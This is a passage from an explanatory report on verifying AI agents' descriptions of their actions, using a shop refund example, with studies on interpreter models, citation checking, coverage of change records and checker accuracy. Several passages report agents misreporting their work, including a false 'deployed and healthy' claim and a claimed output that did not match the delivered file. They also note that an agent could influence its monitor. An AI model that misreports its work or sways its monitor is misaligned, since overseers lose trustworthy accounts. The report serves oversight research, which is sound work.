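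A language model wrote most of the questions and answers and did much of the grading, which could have distorted the results. But when a DeepSeek model did every step for a second set of questions, the gap between the reports and the full record was almost the same (39.8 points against 40.7). The 92.7% is slightly too high because the researchers dropped the few questions that a reader of the full record got completely wrong.

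More importantly, the full record in this study included the agent's own reasoning and comments. An interpreter that saw only the changed files could not have learned about the server error, because the agent described that risk in words but changed nothing in response. The 92.7% is therefore not an estimate for an interpreter that reads only state diffs. Replacing the self-report entirely would lose some information that users want and only the agent can provide.

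For the refund, compression is easy to avoid because an interpreter can mention all seven changes in a short paragraph. In a task with 3,000 changed rows, it has to omit some of them, and a single changed email address could easily be covered only by a phrase like "and other customer records".

### Three replies to the argument

Defenders of a separate interpreter can point to three differences between it and the agent.

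**The interpreter has no stake in the task.** Nobody will judge it by whether the refund went through, so it isn't under the pressure that leads some agents to report success. That removes only one of the five causes of error. The false alarms in AuditBench, for example, came from models that had done none of the work in the logs. Other incentives can also bias the interpreter. A company that sells the agent might prefer an interpreter that rarely reports problems, and training an interpreter on users' approval could teach it to be reassuring. Text that the agent wrote into the records can also influence the interpreter.

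The interpretation can be rerun without changing anything in the shop, whereas repeating the agent's work could issue a second refund. Reruns can expose errors that don't recur every time. Anand and colleagues gave the models some of the same events in two formats, as raw logs and as simplified lists of what acted on what. Of 75 false alarms, only one occurred with both formats. Reporting only what an interpreter found in both would remove all but one of these false alarms, but it might also leave out real events found in only one.

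Rerunning a model doesn't help when it makes the same error every time, such as treating every row in the refunds table as a completed refund. Reruns also can't supply a fact that the rows don't contain, and a hundred identical answers might make the manager more confident than the evidence justifies.

**Others can check an interpreter's description against the records.** For example, Zheng and colleagues could identify the misreadings of vmstat and lsof because Aly's team had published its reports and the underlying logs were public. When an agent instead explains from memory why it did something, there may be nothing to compare the explanation with.

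However, being able to check a description against the records doesn't make it more accurate unless somebody checks it, and the manager wanted a description because the rows were hard to read. Being able to check helps most with claims that a person can verify quickly, such as the new email address, and least with claims about a pattern across thousands of entries.

### When the agent and the interpreter are wrong together

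A second account is most useful when its errors fall in different places from those of the first. Suppose the agent is wrong about whether the refund went through in 20% of tasks and the interpreter is wrong in 10%. If the errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% of tasks. If the errors have a correlation ρ, the share becomes

P(both wrong) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)),

where p and q are the two error rates. With p = 0.20, q = 0.10 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.08, or 8%.

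| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72% | 78% |
| Only the agent wrong | 18% | 12% |
| Only the interpreter wrong | 8% | 2% |
| Both wrong | 2% | 8% |
| Chance that an answer they agree on is wrong | 2.7% | 9.3% |

The interpreter is equally accurate in both columns, but it repeats one in ten of the agent's mistakes when their errors are independent and four in ten when they are correlated. The two accounts also agree more often when their errors are correlated (86% instead of 74%), so the manager would see fewer disagreements and might wrongly conclude that the system was working better.

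The two models' errors could have a correlation of 0.5 even if the models weren't similar in general. This would happen if just under 8% of tasks contained a misleading detail that caused both models to make an error, such as a status of "refunded" on an order whose payout had failed, and their other errors were independent.

AuditBench gives some evidence of how often different models make the same mistake. When five models read the simplified lists, 350 of the false alarms were each raised by only one or two models, and 19 were each raised by four or more. Anand and colleagues call this overlap small and suggest combining several models to reduce false alarms.

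The overlap is still larger than chance would produce. Fourteen of the 19 shared false alarms came from deciding whether a stretch of log contained an attack, where the models' false-alarm rates were 8%, 8%, 17%, 79% and 80%. If the models had erred independently at those rates, four or more would have flagged the same harmless stretch about 3 times in 145, but this happened 14 times. The estimate is rough because neighboring stretches may contain the same suspicious-looking script, so the 14 cases may have fewer separate causes. The models' reliance on names explains much of the overlap, since a file called DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat looks suspicious to almost any reader.

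Models from the same company also had similar false-alarm rates in that task. The two GPT models had the same rate, and the two Gemini models differed by a single stretch. This suggests that an agent and an interpreter from the same model family are likely to share more errors than a pair from different families, although similar rates don't prove that the models flagged the same stretches.

All five models in that comparison read the same logs, whereas an agent and its interpreter have partly different evidence. This difference should make their errors less correlated when the errors come from the agent's limited view, such as reporting a payout that the bank later rejects. It would not help when both lack the same fact. If neither has evidence that the shop's software is connected to a test account, both will report a refund every time, and so will a third model from another company.

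## Checking a generated description against the records

If an agent and its interpreter can make the same mistake, their agreement is weak evidence that a description is correct, and asking a third model may add little. Comparing each sentence of the description with the rows in the change records is more useful, and an ordinary program can do much of this. The program can block any sentence that conflicts with the rows, though this doesn't guarantee a good description.

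### One claim at a time

Suppose a language model drafts this for the manager: "The agent requested a $42 refund for order 1187, and the shop queued the payout. Nothing else changed." The shop could check the draft in five steps.

1. The model splits the draft into claims that can each be true or false separately.
2. It attaches to each claim the identifiers of the rows that support it.
3. A program looks up those rows in the state diff and compares their values with the claim.
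4. The program tests words like "all", "only" and "nothing else" against the whole diff, not just the cited rows.
5. A person or a separate model judges whatever remains, such as whether "requested" is the right word.

| Claim | Cited rows | What the program does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund is for order 1187 | 1, 2 | Compares the order numbers | Pass |
| The amount is $42 | 2 | Divides 4200 by 100 | Pass |
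| The shop queued the payout | 5 | Checks the state and the refund number | Pass |
| Nothing else changed | None | Looks for rows that the other claims don't account for | Fail, because of row 7 |

The model can't cite a row for the last claim, because the evidence would be an absence of rows. Checking a claim such as "all 120 prices rose by 10%" also requires the whole diff. The program can test that claim by applying the rule to the old table, as with executable explanations.

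Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues built a similar system, Sauron (*Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, 2026). It grades an agent's work against written criteria, such as "The stored house-fund goal is $20,000." A model proposes claims, each with a type of evidence and the location of its source. Code fetches the sources and rejects any claim whose source it can't find. Code also checks exact claims, such as a stored value or the order of two events. A separate model call, given only the claim and the cited passage, checks each claim that needs interpretation.

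Sauron doesn't treat an empty search result as proof that something never happened, because the search may have covered only part of the record. Before accepting a claim that an agent never used a certain tool, the code checks every recorded call. It is less strict about free text, where it accepts a stored value that contains the expected words, so "approved" would match "not approved".

In a test with 637 pairs of runs, Sauron caught 97% of the deliberately inserted failures and wrongly flagged 2% of the matching clean runs. It did especially well when an agent's action had silently failed to change anything. In those cases, two other judges that had the agent's full log flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones. All the runs came from one agent doing personal-assistant tasks, so the rates may differ for other agents or tasks.

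In the same study, sending exact claims to the model instead of to code made no measurable difference to accuracy, while removing the model's check of interpretive claims lowered the F1 score from 0.96 to 0.93. But exact claims were fairly rare in that test. Code may help more with a description of a refund, which consists mostly of exact claims. Also, text that an agent has written into a row can't influence a program that only compares numbers.

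### A real record can support the wrong claim

A model could cite row 2 for "The customer received $42", and the program would find that the row exists, belongs to order 1187 and contains 4200. But the row's status is "pending", and nothing in it shows that the customer received anything.

*Advancing ESG Intelligence* (2026), on AI agents for sustainable finance, requires three things of a faithful citation: the source exists, it supports the statement, and the model used it to write the statement. Code can easily establish only the first. Zheng, Hou and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents*, which describes a memory system for agents. Their program checks that each cited piece of evidence exists, but they leave the model to interpret it and don't treat the label "fact" as proof that something is true.

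Coding agents often cite real evidence that doesn't support their claims. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent reported that its fix was "deployed and healthy" in production. The health check was real, but it was run on an older version, and the new one had not yet started. Another agent reported "All clean" because a code checker had printed that it had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. That message can also appear when the checker has found problems, and a later run did find one. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

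Code can catch some of these errors if each citation identifies a version as well as an object. For example, a program could compare the delivered file with the version the agent tested. For the refund, a citation should include the row's position in the change log, because the status in row 2 may later change from "pending" to "failed".

The third condition, that the model actually used the source, matters less to the manager. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) warns that a model may answer from memory and then attach a plausible citation. If row 5 supports "the shop queued the payout", that sentence is true even if the model didn't use the row to write it. But a model that writes from memory is more likely to be wrong about an unusual refund, so the shop would still need to check every description.

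### Why the description should say "requested"

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks what kind of evidence each claim needs. Language models propose checks, run them and review the results, but only ordinary code can give a verdict. Some claims can be checked using only the agent's recorded tool calls. Others require inspecting what the agent delivered, because the tool calls alone can neither confirm nor refute them. If a check comes back "unavailable" and every other check holds, the verdict is "partial" instead of "verified".

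Checking the claim "The customer has been repaid" means confirming at least that the shop recorded a refund, that it queued a payout, and that the provider paid. At 14:02 the first two are confirmed but the third can't be checked, so the verdict is "partial". The shop's own records, which are complete, are enough to check "The agent requested a $42 refund". The description should therefore use "requested" until the provider confirms the payment. After that it could read "The provider reports sending $42", which remains true even if the customer's bank later returns the money.

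A program can enforce this with a short list of words and the records each word requires. For instance, it could reject "paid", "received" and "refunded" unless the claim cites a notice from the provider. The list is necessary because row 1 has the status "refunded", so a simple comparison of values would accept the word.

### Coverage and the leftover row

Checking citations can't reveal what a description leaves out. Zhao and colleagues borrow auditing's distinction between *occurrence*, which means that recorded events really happened, and *completeness*, which means that the record includes every event. The same distinction applies to a description of the records. Citations address occurrence by linking each claim to the rows that support it. Completeness requires a separate coverage check that every row is linked to a claim.

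The leftover rows are the rows in the diff that no accepted claim accounts for and that don't match anything on a fixed list of housekeeping changes.

| Rows | Accounted for by | Share of the diff |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | "Refund requested" | 5 of 7 |
| 6 | The housekeeping list | 1 of 7 |
| 7 | Nothing | 1 of 7 |

The claims cover 71% of the changes, or 86% with the housekeeping row. The leftover row matters much more than the percentage. In a task that changed 3,000 rows, a description could cover 99.97% of them and still omit the one changed email address. The program should therefore print every leftover row, even if nobody has a good description for it: "Also changed: customer 208, email, from dana@example.com to d.reyes@example.net."

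A model could reach full coverage by writing "The agent updated the shop's records" and citing all seven rows. To prevent this, the program can count a changed field as covered only if the claim gives the field's new value or describes a type of effect known to change that field. It should also check that the rows a claim cites belong together. Rows 3 and 4 contain no order number, so they should count toward the refund only if they share a transaction number with row 2.

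A person has to write the housekeeping list, because the model might classify row 7 as routine if it could add to the list. Coverage is also limited to the changes that the diff records. Zhao and colleagues argue that one exception contradicts a claim like "nothing else changed", but supporting the claim requires evidence that the record is complete.

### Three ways to use the model

The shop can give the language model more or less freedom.

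| Design | Errors it prevents | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes free prose with citations, and a program checks it | Invented rows, wrong values, false "all" and "only" claims | Misleading words, wrong purposes, citations that don't support the claim |
| The model chooses from a fixed list of effect types, and a program writes the sentence | All of the above except wrong choices of rows, plus misleading words of the model's own | The wrong type, or no suitable type |
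| The model drafts rules, a person approves them, and a program applies them | Any new error by the model after approval | Mistakes the reviewer missed, outdated rules, effects without a rule |

A description in free prose can include anything, such as the new email address. It can also use the word "corrected" for the agent's change to the address, and comparing values will not show that this judgment is unsupported.

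With a fixed list of event types, the model might return only "refund_requested, rows 1–5". The program takes the amount and order number from the rows and puts them into a sentence that a developer wrote. Because the model doesn't write the amount, it can't change "$42" to "$420". It can still choose the wrong type, for example if the refunds table also holds requests that a supervisor rejected. If the list has no type for changed contact details, the model may assign row 7 to the closest one. An "other" type that makes the program print the raw row avoids this.

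A developer can add conditions to each type, such as requiring a payout request before "refund_requested" applies. Each added condition leaves less for the model to decide. If the conditions fully determine the type, the shop no longer needs the model to read each refund, and the second design is then the same as the third.

Approved rules have the same strengths and weaknesses as other rules written in advance. The shop can test them with injected damage before using them, but an error that gets past the reviewer will appear in every refund. The rules suit a shop with thousands of similar refunds much better than they suit a general assistant.

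A system can combine the designs. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) reconstructs a shopping cart by replaying the agent's successful tool calls, and uses a model only for questions that can't be answered from the record, such as the quality of a reply to a customer. The shop could similarly apply approved rules to rows 1–6, have a model draft a sentence about row 7, and show the raw row beside that sentence.

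### How accurate are the checkers?

In *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can detect when a commit message doesn't match the code change it describes. They had a model alter accurate messages in seven ways, such as naming the wrong file or leaving out a change. After filtering, they had 19,967 altered messages and 32,160 accurate ones. In a manual check of 700 altered messages, only six were still accurate.

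On average, six open-weight models caught about 64% of the inaccurate messages and wrongly flagged about 14% of the accurate ones. The paper swaps the two underlying figures, reporting that the models caught 85.95% of the inaccurate messages and accepted 63.8% of the accurate ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures as labeled would give an overall accuracy of 47%, but the paper reports 63%, which matches the figures once they are switched back. The paper's detection rates for each kind of error also fit only the corrected version.

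The results varied a good deal by kind of error. These are the shares that three of the stronger models caught with a simple prompt:

| What was wrong with the message | Kimi K2 | gpt-oss-20B | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong file | 91% | 90% | 79% |
| Extra change that didn't happen | 94% | 96% | 84% |
| Omitted change | 85% | 81% | 73% |
| Wrong purpose | 67% | 52% | 50% |

Code could find a wrong file name without a model. Wrong purposes are harder to detect because the purpose often isn't in the diff. In one example, a developer removed a line used for debugging because of a bug, but the altered message gave the purpose as "for improved monitoring". gpt-oss-20B accepted this message with all four prompts the researchers tried. Telling Kimi K2 to reason step by step raised its detection of wrong purposes to 82%, but it also raised the share of accurate messages it rejected from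 17% to 22%.

False alarms matter most when errors are rare. If 2% of descriptions are wrong, a checker with the average rates above would raise about 150 alarms per 1,000 descriptions. Only 13 of them would point to actual errors, so staff would soon stop reading the alarms. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably do better, but a low false-alarm rate will still matter.

In *HalluJudge*, Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues (2026) checked comments that AI reviewers had written about code changes at the software company Atlassian. They counted a comment as failing if any of its claims lacked support in the code change. People labeled 143 comments and found 32 that failed. The best of eight setups, Gemini 3 with a prompt that made it consider several lines of reasoning, reached an F1 score of 0.85. A simple prompt reached 0.82 and cost $0.009 per comment.

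The F1 score of 0.85 is probably less impressive than it looks. One of the study's other F1 scores isn't the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, as it normally would be, but it fits an average over failing and passing comments. If the study calculated all its scores this way, a checker that never flagged anything would score 0.68. HalluJudge also has the model give one score for the whole comment, so it doesn't show which claim failed.

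Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also compared HalluJudge's verdicts with developers' reactions to 557 comments. At best, 72% of the comments that HalluJudge accepted had a thumbs-up, compared with 66% of all the comments. Developers may dislike a comment that is accurate but unhelpful, so their reactions are a weak test of accuracy, whether or not they match the verdicts.

### Does the checker need its own checker?

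If the shop doesn't trust a language model to describe the refund, it may seem odd to trust another to check the description. A third model could check the second, but the shop would have the same reason to doubt it.

A second checker helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Yang and colleagues' detector missed 13% of the unfaithful claims in agents' reports, and a second model with the same weaknesses would miss them too.

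It is better if fewer results depend on a model's judgment. Code that looks up a row, compares an amount and lists unmatched items is simple enough for a person to verify once. Some results that a model finds are also easy to confirm without trusting it. In one of Sun and colleagues' cases, the benchmark gave full marks to an agent's program for finding a matrix's largest eigenvalue. Their system tested 4,083 inputs and found one that anyone can run to see the program's answer break the task's own condition.

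Sun and colleagues' system still relies on models to choose what to check and to judge whether the evidence is good enough. Given five attempts at each task, it picked a successful run in 30 of the 36 tasks that had both successes and failures, compared with 24 for a simpler method using the same model. The scoring gave credit if any run tied for first place was successful, which may have favored a system with only a few possible verdicts. In two of the six misses, the system verified a failed run because its checks relied on the state the agent had left behind. In two others, it rejected the only successful run because it read one requirement too literally. In the last two, it couldn't run the decisive checks.

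The objection is therefore right about claims that need interpretation, but an imperfect checker can still be useful. If it wrongly rejects a claim, the program can print the raw rows instead, which is only less convenient for the manager. If it wrongly accepts one, anyone can still check the cited rows. The shop can also estimate how often the checker wrongly accepts claims by having a person compare a random sample of accepted claims with their rows. If all 200 claims in a sample are right, the true error rate is probably below 1.5%, at least until the shop changes its model or its database.
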